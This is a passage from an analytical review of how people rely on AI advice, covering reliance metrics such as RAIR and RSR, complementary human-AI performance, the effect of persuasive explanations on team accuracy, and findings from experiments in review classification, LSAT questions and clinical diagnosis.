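This assumes that the person never changes an answer on which both parties agree. On questions with more than two options, the parties may also give different wrong answers, and the formula then assumes that she doesn't go on to find the right one. If the loan officer has a RAIR of 0.7 and an RSR of 0.6, the team's accuracy is

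64 + 16 × 0.6 + 16 × 0.7 = 64 + 9.6 + 11.2 = 84.8%

Either party alone would reach 80%. The officer gives up 6.4 right answers of her own and gains 11.2 of the model's.

The formula also gives the conditions for complementary performance, in which the team beats both the officer alone and the model alone. The team beats the officer if m × RAIR is greater than h × (1 − RSR), meaning she gains more right answers than she loses by following the model. It beats the model if h × RSR is greater than m × (1 − RAIR), meaning she corrects more of the model's errors than she rejects of its right answers. When h and m are equal, both conditions reduce to RAIR + RSR > 1.

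The threshold is 1 because RAIR and RSR add up to about 1 for anyone who can't tell good advice from bad, however often they follow the model. For example, someone who adopts the model's answer in 70% of disagreements, whether it is right or wrong, has a RAIR of 0.7 and an RSR of 0.3. The loan officer's sum is 1.3, and her gain over either party is 0.3 × 16 = 4.8 points. Both ratios are needed because she could have a high RAIR just from giving in easily, or a high RSR just from being stubborn.

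Schemmer and colleagues measured both shares in an experiment with 200 people, one of whom they excluded. Participants judged whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine or fake, saw a model's answer, and judged again. Half the participants also saw the words that had most influenced the model. The model's usual accuracy was 86%, but the researchers picked the reviews so that it was right on half of them.

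| | Model's answer only | Answer and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

In the study by Schemmer and colleagues, people who saw only the model's answer switched to it in 29.6% of the cases where it was right and they were wrong (the RAIR), and in 28.1% of the cases where it was wrong and they were right. These rates are nearly equal, so people seem to have been reluctant to switch rather than good at telling right advice from wrong. Schemmer and colleagues instead take the RSR of 71.9%, the share of the latter cases in which people kept their own answer, as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. With highlighted words, the switching rates were 38.9% and 30.5%, which suggests some ability to discriminate, though the evidence for the increase in RAIR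 is borderline (p = 0.05).

Schemmer and colleagues also describe the low RAIR as severe under-reliance. That description fits the outcome, but it is less clear that the participants' strategy was wrong. On these 16 reviews the model did no better than chance, while people working alone were right slightly more than half the time. Someone who knew those two rates, and couldn't tell one kind of review from another, should have kept her own answer every time. The participants didn't know how accurate the model was, so they could hardly have worked this out in advance.

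### Why agreement with the model reveals so little

RAIR and RSR require the person's first answer, which a concurrent experiment doesn't record. Researchers can still count how often people's final answers match the model's, and sometimes use this rate to measure reliance. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) worked out what this rate implies about accuracy on yes-or-no questions.

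Agreeing with a model as often as it is right is a poor goal in itself, because a person's accuracy also depends on which answers she accepts. Suppose a model answers 7 out of 10 questions correctly and a person accepts 7 of its answers. If she accepts the 7 right answers and corrects the three errors, her accuracy is 100%. If she instead accepts all three errors and rejects three right answers, her accuracy is 40%. If she can't tell right answers from wrong ones, she will on average accept 70% of each. Her expected accuracy is then 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%, which is 12 points lower than if she had accepted every answer.

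The loan officer's results are similarly ambiguous. With a RAIR of 0.7 and an RSR of 0.6, her final answers match the model's in 85.6% of cases, but this includes the 68% of all cases where the two agreed from the start. Another officer could agree with the model equally often and have an accuracy anywhere from 65.6% to 94.4%.

Schoeffer and colleagues also imagine two kinds of explanation with opposite effects on agreement. At first, people agree with a 70%-accurate model half the time, at random, and are right half the time. One explanation makes them far too suspicious. They agree with the model on only 30% of questions, all of which it got right, so they correct all its errors but also reject its right answers on another 40% of questions. The other explanation raises agreement to 90%, but people now accept every error and reject only right answers. Accuracy is 60% in both cases, so a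 researcher who measured only accuracy would rate the two explanations equally.

Agreement alone can also make accuracy rise. If people can't tell good advice from bad, and the model has accuracy a and they agree with it at rate A, their expected accuracy is

A × a + (1 − A) × (1 − a)

Expected accuracy rises as people agree with the model more often, provided the model is better than chance. With a model that is 70% accurate, raising agreement from 50% to 90% would raise expected accuracy from 50% to 66%, even if people learned nothing about the model's errors. But if people can't tell when the model is wrong, their expected accuracy can't exceed the model's. An experiment that finds higher accuracy with an explanation therefore needs to check whether people caught more errors or just agreed more often.

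To separate the two, Schoeffer and colleagues propose a quality score that runs from 0, for the worst accuracy possible at a given rate of agreement, to 1, for the best. One drawback is that the expected score for someone who agrees at random depends on how often she agrees. With the 70%-accurate model, it is 0.7 if she agrees 30% of the time and 0.3 if she agrees 70% of the time. Researchers who compare two groups with different rates of agreement should therefore also calculate the score expected from random agreement in each group.

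### Three ways of scoring the same decision

In their 2026 review, Raees and Papangelis found that the 22 studies scored appropriate reliance in three ways. Ten used what they call the Traditional view, which is based only on the model's advice and the person's final answer. Ten used the Appropriateness view, which comes from Schemmer and colleagues and uses RAIR and RSR. Two used the Dominance view, which Cabitza and colleagues proposed in 2023 to capture how a system's influence on people helps or harms their decisions. Researchers often use it in high-stakes fields such as medicine.

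If an initial answer, a piece of advice and a final answer are each scored as right or wrong, there are eight possible combinations. The review lists the label each combination gets under each view.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not scored | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not scored | Beneficial under-reliance |
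| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not scored | Detrimental under-reliance |
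| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not scored | Beneficial reliance |

The views differ most visibly on the case of a person who is wrong, hears good advice and takes it. In the Traditional view this is appropriate reliance, while in the Dominance view it is beneficial over-reliance. Because over-reliance is not always a failure in the Dominance view, two papers could both report more of it, with one describing a failure and the other a benefit.

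The Traditional view also counts a person as over-relying when she and the model were both wrong from the start and she kept her answer. People will therefore seem to over-rely more on tasks where their errors overlap heavily with the model's, even if advice never changes their minds. In the second four-cell table, where both parties are wrong on 16 cases out of 100, an officer who ignored the model would be counted as over-relying on 16 of the model's 20 errors. If the errors were independent, she would be counted as over-relying on only 4 of the 20.

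The choice of measures can also favour caution over accuracy. Of the 22 studies, 13 reported over-reliance separately, but only 8 reported under-reliance separately. Researchers who measure only over-reliance will miss the good advice that people reject when they become more cautious.

All three views depend on whether the final answer was right, so the example of the identical loan applicants is a problem for each of them. They also assume that a right answer exists. Raees and Papangelis point out that there may be no fixed right answer when a model generates text, and that a person can edit the text instead of accepting or rejecting it. Existing measures don't cover such cases well.

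### Does the team have to beat both parties?

Schemmer and colleagues make complementary performance part of the definition of appropriate reliance. In their view, a person relies appropriately only if the team is more accurate than either the person or the model alone, whatever her RAIR and RSR. The participants in their experiment did not meet this standard. *In Search of Verifiability* separates the two ideas, because appropriate reliance concerns how a person behaves, while complementary performance concerns how accurate a team is. But it also calls complementary performance "the holy grail" and recommends judging teams on their overall performance. If a person and a model together do worse than the model alone, an organisation needs a reason other than performance to keep the person involved.

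*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* argues that complementary performance is a poor standard on its own. One reason it gives is that the standard only compares the team with its better member. Two partners who are right 30% and 35% of the time pass if together they reach 36%, although no one should act on their answers. The average can also hide harm to some groups. A team that makes six fewer errors than its better member about salaried applicants but two more about the self-employed passes overall, even though it serves the self-employed worse. People in a hospital or a court also need decisions to be fair, not just accurate, and need someone to be accountable for them.

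The test is also hard to pass. The paper cites a meta-analysis of more than 100 studies by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), who found that teams often beat people working alone but on average did not beat both parties. On prediction tasks, the combined effect was negative. Defenders of the test may conclude that most existing teams aren't good enough. The results are evidence against the test only if a team can be worth having without passing it.

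Following the other party can be appropriate even when the team does no better than its better member. If a model never makes a mistake, a person who always follows it will always be right, but the team cannot beat the model. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* concludes that complementary performance, in which the team does better than either party alone, is evidence that a team is reliable, but is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. The paper notes that a tie with the better party could also count as a pass, in which case the perfect model would no longer be a counterexample. However, a team could then pass even if the person added nothing.

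The paper's own standard comes from a theory of knowledge called computational reliabilism. Under this theory, a patient or a judge has good reason to accept a result if it comes from a process that usually gets such tasks right. A record of complementary performance supports the belief that a process is reliable. So does evidence that the process meets the scientific standards of its field, and that the institution trains its staff, monitors errors and rechecks the system after updates.

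The paper gives the hypothetical example of a forensic examiner who works with a speaker-recognition tool. Each is accurate within the conditions for which the lab has validated the tool, and they usually agree, so working together improves accuracy only slightly. Every further round of comparison takes up the examiner's scarce time, and she has to document it well enough to withstand cross-examination. The lab's results can be highly reliable without this gain, and pursuing it might delay hearings. The paper therefore advises regulators against making complementary performance a legal requirement.

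Complementary performance seems to be a better test of a human-AI team than of the person in it. A bank deciding whether to pay for an officer as well as a model needs to know whether the pair does better than the model alone. But suppose the model is more accurate than the officer on every kind of application she can recognise. Her best choice is then to follow it every time, so the team can only equal the model. Under Schemmer and colleagues' definition, her reliance is not appropriate, even though she made the best choice given what she knew. She did nothing wrong if she is judged by her strategy or compared with a rational decision-maker.

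Even for judging an arrangement, a pass or a fail leaves out the size of the gain and what it cost. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* proposes a net gain:

net gain = (errors of the better party − errors of the team) − λ × c

Here c is the time or other resources that working together takes, and λ (lambda) is the smallest improvement that an institution will accept per unit of c. In the loan example, the officer with a RAIR of 0.7 and an RSR of 0.6 reduces errors from 20 to 15.2 per 100 applications, a gross gain of 4.8. Suppose that comparing answers takes an extra five minutes per application, or 500 minutes per 100, and that the bank wants to avoid at least one error for every 100 minutes of extra work. Then λ is 0.01, and the net gain is 4.8 − 0.01 × 500 = −0.2. The team makes fewer errors than either party alone, but not by enough to justify the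 time. A bank that accepted one avoided error per 200 minutes would find the extra time justified.

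## When is it enough for an explanation to persuade?

A model's explanation can make a team more accurate without helping anyone spot a mistake. If the model is usually right and the person is often wrong, the explanation only has to make the person accept the model's answers more often. Suppose a hospital's diagnostic program adds a fluent paragraph of reasoning to every answer, and doctors who read it defer to the program more often, whether it is right or wrong. Whether patients benefit depends on how accurate the doctors and the program are on their own.

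### A push towards the model's answer

The formula for team accuracy, both right + h × RSR + m × RAIR, gives the size of the effect. Let the explanation make the person accept advice more often by the same amount d, whether the advice is right or wrong. RAIR then rises by d and RSR falls by d, so team accuracy changes by

m × d − h × d = d × (m − h)

The push is worth d(m − h), where m − h is the model's lead in accuracy. The overlap between the two parties' errors doesn't affect this value, because for given accuracies, more overlap lowers h and m equally.

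Suppose a person has a RAIR of 0.7 and an RSR of 0.6, and an explanation with d = 0.2 raises the RAIR to 0.9 and lowers the RSR to 0.4. The table shows three pairs with independent errors, in cases out of 100.

| | Equal partners | Stronger model | Stronger person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 80 | 60 | 90 |
| Model alone | 80 | 90 | 60 |
| Both right | 64 | 54 | 54 |
| Only the person right (h) | 16 | 6 | 36 |
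| Only the model right (m) | 16 | 36 | 6 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Team before the push | 84.8 | 82.8 | 79.8 |
| Team after the push | 84.8 | 88.8 | 73.8 |

Persuasion is enough when the model is more accurate than the person. She gains 7.2 right answers and loses 1.2, which brings the team closer to the model's accuracy. When the two are equally accurate, she accepts 3.2 more of the model's right answers but gives up 3.2 more of her own, so the team's accuracy doesn't change. When she is more accurate, persuasion lowers the team's accuracy by 6 points. That team was already well below her own 90%, and an explanation that made her more sceptical would have been better.

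A different explanation helps the person keep her right answers, which raises RSR from 0.6 to 0.8 and leaves RAIR unchanged. It adds 3.2 points to team accuracy when the person and the model are equally accurate, but only 1.2 points when the model is stronger. The persuasive explanation added 6 points with the stronger model. A researcher who tested both explanations with a much stronger model and looked only at team accuracy would therefore choose the persuasive one.

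Real explanations may not affect right and wrong advice equally. If RAIR rises by x and RSR falls by y, accuracy changes by m × x − h × y. With the stronger model in the table, m is six times h, so the team still gains if the explanation increases acceptance of wrong advice by almost six times as much as acceptance of right advice. Higher team accuracy is therefore very weak evidence that an explanation helped people tell right advice from wrong.

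### Beating a stronger model takes more

The team beats the model only if the person corrects more of its errors than she rejects of its right answers:

h × RSR > m × (1 − RAIR)

When she did not follow the model and exactly one of them was right, she must have been right more than half the time.

With equal partners, a RAIR of 0.7 and an RSR of 0.6 easily pass this test, because the person corrects 9.6 of the model's errors per 100 cases and rejects 4.8 of its right answers. With the stronger model, the same person corrects 3.6 errors and rejects 10.8 right answers. After the push, she corrects 2.4 errors and rejects 3.6 right answers, so the team reaches 88.8%, just short of the model's 90%. At an RSR of 0.6, she would need a RAIR above 0.9 to beat this model. Even if she never gave up a right answer of her own, she would need a RAIR above 0.83.

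On paper, a still harder push would take the team past the model. With d = 0.3, RAIR reaches 1 and RSR is still 0.3, so the team is right on 91.8 cases. But this assumes that a person who accepts every right answer from the model still rejects three in ten of its wrong answers in human-only cases. The extra 1.8 correct cases depend on her ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, which she had before she saw the explanation and which a merely persuasive explanation may well erode. If she ends up accepting everything, the team is right only on the 90 cases the model gets right.

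An explanation of this kind cannot help if the person fails on every case the model fails on, because h is then zero and she has no right answer with which to correct the model. In the stronger-model example, h is 6 and a perfect chooser would reach 96%, but she would have to find the 6 human-only cases among the 42 in which only one party was right.

### Early experiments had a stronger model

Several studies from before 2021 reported that explanations improved people's decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compared those studies' results with what the models achieved alone. In every study it tabulated, the team did better than the person alone and worse than the model alone. The last column below adds a calculation, the share of the gap between the person's score and the model's that the team closed.

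| Task | Person | Model | Team | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% | 65% |
| Spotting fake reviews (another study) | 54.6% | 86.3% | 74.0% | 61% |
| Guessing a person's income bracket | 65% | 75% | 73% | 80% |
| Judging the nutritional content of food | 46% | 75% | 74% | 97% |
| Estimating house prices (average error) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 | 76% |

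Studies of loan defaults and of the risk of dangerously low blood oxygen had results in the same order.

The rows measured in accuracy have a revealing interpretation. If a person can't tell good advice from bad and adopts the model's answer in a share a of their disagreements, the team's accuracy is

person's accuracy + a × (model's accuracy − person's accuracy)

If a person accepts the model's answer in a random share of disagreements, her expected accuracy moves that same share of the way from her own to the model's. Someone who did so in 65% of disagreements about fake reviews would have reached 74.6% without recognising any errors. Participants didn't necessarily follow the model blindly, because someone who was better at telling good advice from bad, but more reluctant to change her mind, could have reached the same accuracy. Distinguishing these two cases requires RAIR and RSR, or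 at least separate accuracy figures for when the model was right and when it was wrong.

Bansal and colleagues concluded that removing the person would have improved the results in all these studies. They suggested that the large gap in accuracy between the person and the AI left little room for complementary performance, and that it may have led participants to adopt simple rules such as "always trust the AI". They therefore ran their own experiments in which the person and the AI were about equally accurate.

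### Results split by who was stronger

A handful of studies may not be representative. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the person alone, the model alone and the two together. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations of individual scores.

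| Comparison | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Against the better, where the person was stronger | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Against the better, where the model was stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, teams did better than either the person or the model alone when the person was stronger, but worse than the model alone when the model was stronger. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems.

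Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the model. Their example is a paper that used the same interface, participant pool and model accuracy (73%) for different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the team 69%. On pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the team 90%.

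Part of the difference may have nothing to do with judgement. A person who ignores all advice ends up with her own accuracy. That equals the accuracy of the better party if she is stronger than the model, but falls short of it by the whole gap if the model is stronger. People's reluctance to change their answers therefore does much less harm when they are the stronger party. But reluctance can't explain why teams with a stronger person beat her accuracy. For the team to do so, she must have accepted right advice considerably more often than wrong advice, as the participants who classified birds seem to have done.

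Including an explanation made no significant difference in this analysis. The pooled figure combines experiments where persuasion would have helped with others where it would have done harm, so opposite effects may have partly cancelled out. Results also varied widely between experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues attribute 97.7% of the variation in how teams performed, compared with the better of the person or the model alone, to real differences rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to what would happen in any particular hospital or bank.

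The 2024 analysis also predates current models. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, point out that most of its experiments used simple classifiers, so its effect sizes may not carry over to work with today's systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, drew on 420 papers about generative models, which produce text or images, and found much the same pattern. Teams did better than the person alone (g = +0.53) but worse than the better of the person and the model (g = −0.35). This shortfall is larger than the one in the 2024 analysis, but it doesn't show that teamwork has got worse, because the tasks and participants also differ.

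Some details of the new analysis match the arithmetic. The strongest predictor of how much people gained from the model was whether the person or the model performed better alone, and people gained far more when the model did. When the person was stronger, teams did not beat the person alone by a wide margin, so the analysis did not plainly reproduce the clear gain found in 2024. People also improved more on their unaided performance when the model gave an explanation. We would expect this if explanations mostly persuade people and the models usually perform better, but we would also expect it if explanations informed people.

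These findings call for some caution. The comparison with the better party uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments never measured the model alone. Leaving out the most extreme experiments reduces the shortfall to −0.20. AI agents searched for the papers, judged whether they qualified and extracted the numbers, while the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. Vaccaro and colleagues also describe the analysis of what predicts success as exploratory, because studies with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways.

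### Doctors with a model and the model alone

In medicine, doctors can gain little from a model that far outperforms them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial, published in 2024, in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without access to a language model, which Margondai and colleagues identify as GPT-4. Physicians with access had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, against 74% for those without, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points above the group without access. Pushing the physicians towards the model's answers could therefore have raised their scores considerably.

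Doctors in a later study gained more. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested CORA, a system that looks up medical literature and links sources to its answers. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions alone and could revise their answers after seeing CORA's answers and sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with 37 physicians improving and only one getting worse.

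The published counts can be used to test the break-even condition. Among the 736 decisions, only CORA was right at first in 171 (m) and only the physician in 48 (h). RAIR was 64.3% and RSR was 64.6%, so the physicians corrected 31 of CORA's errors and failed to take up 61 of its right answers. The counts imply that CORA alone was right in about 87.5% of the decisions, nearly 5 points more than the physicians with its help. RAIR and RSR add up to 1.29, so the physicians could tell good advice from bad to a useful degree. With help from a model only as accurate as themselves, they would have been right more often than either they or the model alone. To match CORA at the same RSR, they would have needed a RAIR of about 82%.

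The sources had an effect that looks a lot like persuasion. Physicians rated whether each source supported CORA's answer. When they were wrong and CORA was right, they switched to its answer 76.9% of the time if they judged that at least one source supported it, compared with 34.0% otherwise. But when CORA was wrong, they kept only 34.8% of their own right answers if they saw support, compared with 92.0% otherwise. This differs from pure persuasion because the ratings carried some information about who was right. When only one of the two was right, CORA was right in 84% of cases where the physician saw support and 67% where she saw none, so she had good reason to rely on CORA more when she saw support. Even without perceived support, physicians corrected 23 of CORA's errors but passed up 33 of its right answers, so always following CORA would have done better on these questions. The sources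 may not explain all of these differences, because the ratings were not assigned at random and a physician already inclined to believe an answer may also find its sources more convincing.

A doctor answering a multiple-choice question has to drop her own answer before she can adopt the model's, but a randomised study in the 2026 version of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) found that this isn't true of treatment plans. In the study, 101 American generalist physicians wrote plans for cases drawn from real requests for specialist advice. Each wrote two plans with conventional resources, two with access to the model GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Specialists had rated thousands of possible actions in advance, and plans scored higher for including appropriate actions and leaving out harmful ones, with serious errors weighted more heavily.

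Access to AI improved the plans, but they still scored below those of many AI systems working alone. Physicians who used AI exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with the model on average, and they often left out valuable actions it had suggested. If they had included these, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians' plans and the model's. A doctor can add a blood test the model suggests and keep the follow-up visit she thought of herself, so RAIR can rise here without RSR falling. The estimate is optimistic, though, because it adds only suggestions that specialists had approved, and a doctor who was simply more compliant would also copy the inappropriate ones.

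*Evidence-Grounded AI for Musculoskeletal Care* (2026), a study of orthopaedics, shows how advice can even out differences in skill. In the study, 81 physicians at three levels of experience used OrthoPilot, a system that did better alone than the physicians did unassisted. The groups' average accuracy on four diagnostic tasks ranged from 52.5% to 60.9% without help and from 65.0% to 68.0% with it. People who accept all of a model's advice end up with the model's accuracy, whatever they know themselves, so we should expect some narrowing when they rely on the same model.

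A model's advice doesn't necessarily replace a person's own knowledge. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases before and after seeing suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Senior physicians' accuracy rose from 58.7% to 83.3% and less senior physicians' from 42.2% to 68.8%, so the seniors kept nearly all of their lead. Their own knowledge apparently still mattered after they saw the advice, although part of both groups' gains may come from a second look at the same cases.

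### Persuading someone who answers for the decision

A hospital whose model is more accurate than its doctors could let the model decide, unless law or regulation requires human judgement. *In Search of Verifiability* suggests that persuasive explanations may be useful when human judgement is required. They tend to make people trust a recommendation, so they can help the team at least match the model's accuracy, which may be desirable. In the stronger-model example, this added trust gives 6 more patients in 100 the right diagnosis, and a hospital that declined to use persuasive explanations would have to justify that decision to those patients.

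Bansal and colleagues consider the same doctor, who is involved for moral or legal reasons, and imagine explanations that merely soothe her into agreeing with the computer. They call encouraging this "deeply unsatisfactory and ethically fraught". One possible objection is that her patients and the law rely on her to judge. An explanation designed to win her agreement weakens that judgement, which was supposed to justify making her responsible for the result, while she remains responsible.

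The two papers agree more than they seem to. *In Search of Verifiability* also says that it is arguably "naive" to think a person provides meaningful oversight when explanations induce blind trust. Neither paper, then, treats a person's agreement with the model as oversight. They still disagree about whether the additional correct answers are worth having without that oversight.

How the hospital persuades the doctor to rely on the model matters. Suppose it tells her that on cases like these she is right 60% of the time and the model 90%, and that no one has found a way to tell which of the model's answers are wrong. If she then follows the model, she has a good reason, and by the strategy standard her reliance is appropriate. A fluent explanation that would have sounded just as good for a wrong diagnosis gives her no such reason, even if it leads her to accept the same answers. Knowing the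 accuracy figures also lets her reconsider her reliance if they change.

The case for persuasion depends on the model being more accurate than the doctor for the patients at hand, and that may well change. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes a model that gave high-quality advice overall but did worse in complex cases. The researchers therefore also tried showing doctors several options to consider or avoid, instead of a single recommendation, to leave more room for the doctors' own assessment. Suppose the accuracy of the stronger model in the table falls from 90% to 50% on a new group of patients, while the doctor's stays at 60%. With her original RAIR and RSR, the team would be right in 62% of cases, more than either alone. After the push, it would be right in only 60%, the same as the doctor alone.

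The errors also have to be about equally serious. The push gained 7.2 right answers and lost 1.2. If each lost answer does more than six times as much harm as each gained answer prevents, patients are worse off even though accuracy went up. This could happen if the model tends to miss a rare emergency that a doctor would recognise at a glance. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that where rare errors are extremely serious, it may be worth keeping people involved to prevent them, even if the model is cheaper and more accurate on average.

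### What is left of oversight

A doctor who accepts every diagnosis from a program may still do useful work. She can explain the diagnosis to the patient, notice that the program was given the wrong patient's scan, or report that its answers have looked odd since the last update. But these jobs are different from checking each diagnosis, and she can do most of them without pretending to make the decision.

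Rules on human oversight often assume that the person overseeing a model checks its output. Margondai and colleagues cite Green's (2022) survey of 41 government policies that require people to oversee algorithms. Green concluded that people largely can't do what the policies require, so the policies can lend legitimacy to flawed systems and create a false sense of security. Fink (2024) applied this argument to Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. Persuasive explanations would make the problem worse, since they lead people to sign off on every decision and make them less likely to find anything wrong.

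Margondai and colleagues recommend giving people the tasks where they add something, such as handling exceptions, and openly automating the rest. They also want regulators to set performance standards for the person and the system together, such as how many errors they catch, instead of only requiring someone to be present, as current rules do. An organisation can measure this performance by planting known errors among the model's answers and counting how many the reviewer finds.

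The stronger-model example shows why such a test is needed alongside a measure of accuracy. Of the model's 10 errors per 100 cases, the doctor could have corrected 6. She corrected 3.6 before the push and 2.4 after it, while the team's accuracy rose from 82.8% to 88.8%. A hospital that tracked only accuracy would report that its doctors were working better with the model, and would miss that they were correcting fewer of its errors.

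## Do explanations help when person and model are equally accurate?

When a person and a model are equally accurate, an explanation that only persuades the person to agree with the model more often doesn't change the team's accuracy. To help, an explanation has to increase the person's agreement with the model's right answers more than with its wrong ones. Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations do this in an experiment where people and the model were equally accurate on their own.

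### An experiment with level partners

The researchers chose three tasks that people can do without training. In two, participants judged whether beer reviews or Amazon book reviews were mostly positive or mostly negative. In the third, they answered multiple-choice questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) that test reasoning about short arguments. The researchers recruited 1,626 people through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, with about 100 in each condition of each task.

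In pilot studies, people working alone were right on 87% of beer reviews, 85% of book reviews and 67% of LSAT questions. The researchers then selected 50 unambiguous reviews of each kind so that the model was right on 42 (84%), and 20 LSAT questions so that it was right on 13 (65%). They matched the accuracies by choosing items, so the model's mistakes were genuine.

One group worked alone. The other groups all saw the model's answer and its confidence, and most also saw an explanation. On the reviews, the conditions were:

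- Confidence only, with no explanation.
- Top answer: highlights on the words that counted most towards the model's answer.
- Top two: the same, plus highlights in a second colour on the words that counted towards the opposite answer.
- Adaptive: highlights for one answer when the model was confident, and for both when it was not.
- Adaptive with expert highlights: the same rule, but one of the researchers picked the phrases.

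Highlighted words can't show how an argument works, so LSAT participants read short written arguments instead. The researchers found no program that could write reasonable ones, so one of them took the explanations of the right answers from a preparation book and shortened each to at most two sentences. The book did not argue for the wrong options, so the same researcher wrote a supporting argument for each, in the same tone and of similar length.

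Because every explanation group also saw the confidence score, the experiment measured what an explanation adds to that score. Participants saw the model's answer before giving their own, so their RAIR and RSR are unknown. After each item, they learned whether they had been right.

The pay scheme for the reviews rewarded people for beating the model. Each right answer earned 5 cents, with a bonus of 50 cents for accuracy above 90% or $1 for accuracy above 95%. Someone who copied the model on all 50 reviews would earn $2.10 and no bonus, while someone with 48 right answers would earn $3.40. The LSAT scheme did less to discourage copying. It paid a bonus of $1, $2 or $3 for reaching 30%, 50% or 85% accuracy, so someone who always copied the model would still get the $2 bonus.

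### Explanations added nothing to the confidence score

| Beer reviews | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 82% |
| Model alone | 84% |
| Person with the model's answer and confidence | 89% |
| The same, with the top answer explained | 88% |

On all three tasks, every group that worked with the model beat both the model alone and people alone. In relative terms, the confidence group's average score was 2.2% higher than unassisted people's on book reviews and 20.1% higher on LSAT questions. But no form of explanation significantly improved on the confidence group's score.

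The groups here were large enough to make the finding of "no significant difference" informative, which it might not be in a small experiment. On beer reviews, the spread of individual scores implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2.5 to +0.6 percentage points for the effect of explaining the top answer, so a sizeable benefit is very unlikely.

The confidence score was hard to beat because it already separated most of the model's errors from its right answers. For the adaptive condition, the researchers split the 50 beer reviews at the model's median confidence of 89.2%, and 7 of its 8 errors fell in the low-confidence half. Someone who followed the model on the 25 high-confidence reviews would get 24 right. If they ignored it on the other 25 and matched the unaided average of 82%, their total would be 89%, the same as the confidence group's. People may also find the low-confidence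 reviews harder, so the match could be partly luck. But some participants did describe such a rule. In 409 written accounts of how people had used the model, 90 people mentioned its confidence, and 24 of them named a threshold above which they tended to accept its answer, mostly between 80% and 100%.

Few people used the explanations to check the model. Of the 138 who mentioned using them, 17 said they did so to judge the model's reasoning, and 29 said they used the highlights to skim the review.

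Adaptive explanations partly changed people's behaviour as intended. On low-confidence reviews, people agreed with the model less often when they saw arguments for both answers than when they saw arguments only for the model's answer. But final accuracy did not significantly improve, and a person who distrusts the model on a difficult review still has to judge it correctly herself. Expert highlights did not help either, although people liked them better. On beer reviews, 53% of participants rated the expert's adaptive explanations as useful, compared with 38% for the model's.

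### More right answers accepted, and more wrong ones

Although overall accuracy was similar, people who saw the top answer explained on beer reviews and LSAT questions were more accurate than the confidence group when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues conclude that explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answer whether or not it was correct.

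The model was right on 42 reviews and wrong on 8, so in the average, a rise of one percentage point in accuracy on the 42 cancels a fall of more than five points on the 8.

An explanation that only persuaded people to accept the model's answer more often would produce much the same totals. On beer reviews, the model was only 2 points more accurate than unassisted people. Even if an explanation made people 20 percentage points more likely to accept the model's answer when they disagreed with it, whether or not the model was right, their total accuracy would rise by just 0.4 points.

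The source of the LSAT explanations may have contributed to this result. An argument that a model generates for its own wrong answer may contain a gap that a careful reader can find. In this experiment, a person who knew the right answer wrote the arguments and tried to make each wrong option sound reasonable, so there may have been few such gaps. However, the highlights on beer reviews came from a method that estimates which words influenced the model, and they also made people less accurate when the model was wrong.

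### Why book reviews came out differently

On book reviews, explaining the top answer raised accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the model's mistakes were easy to spot, since most people judged those reviews correctly without help. After each review, participants learned whether they and the model had been right, so a few obvious errors may have taught them to be wary. One participant reported taking the model's advice for a few rounds, getting two answers wrong, and then reading every review carefully. In written accounts, 30% of book-review participants said they mostly ignored the model, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for the LSAT.

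People also had less to gain from the model on book reviews. On the other two tasks, the model was right on many items that people often got wrong, but the book reviews had few such items. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to overlapping errors. Although the accuracies were similar, the model's errors correlated much more strongly with people's errors on book reviews than on the other tasks.

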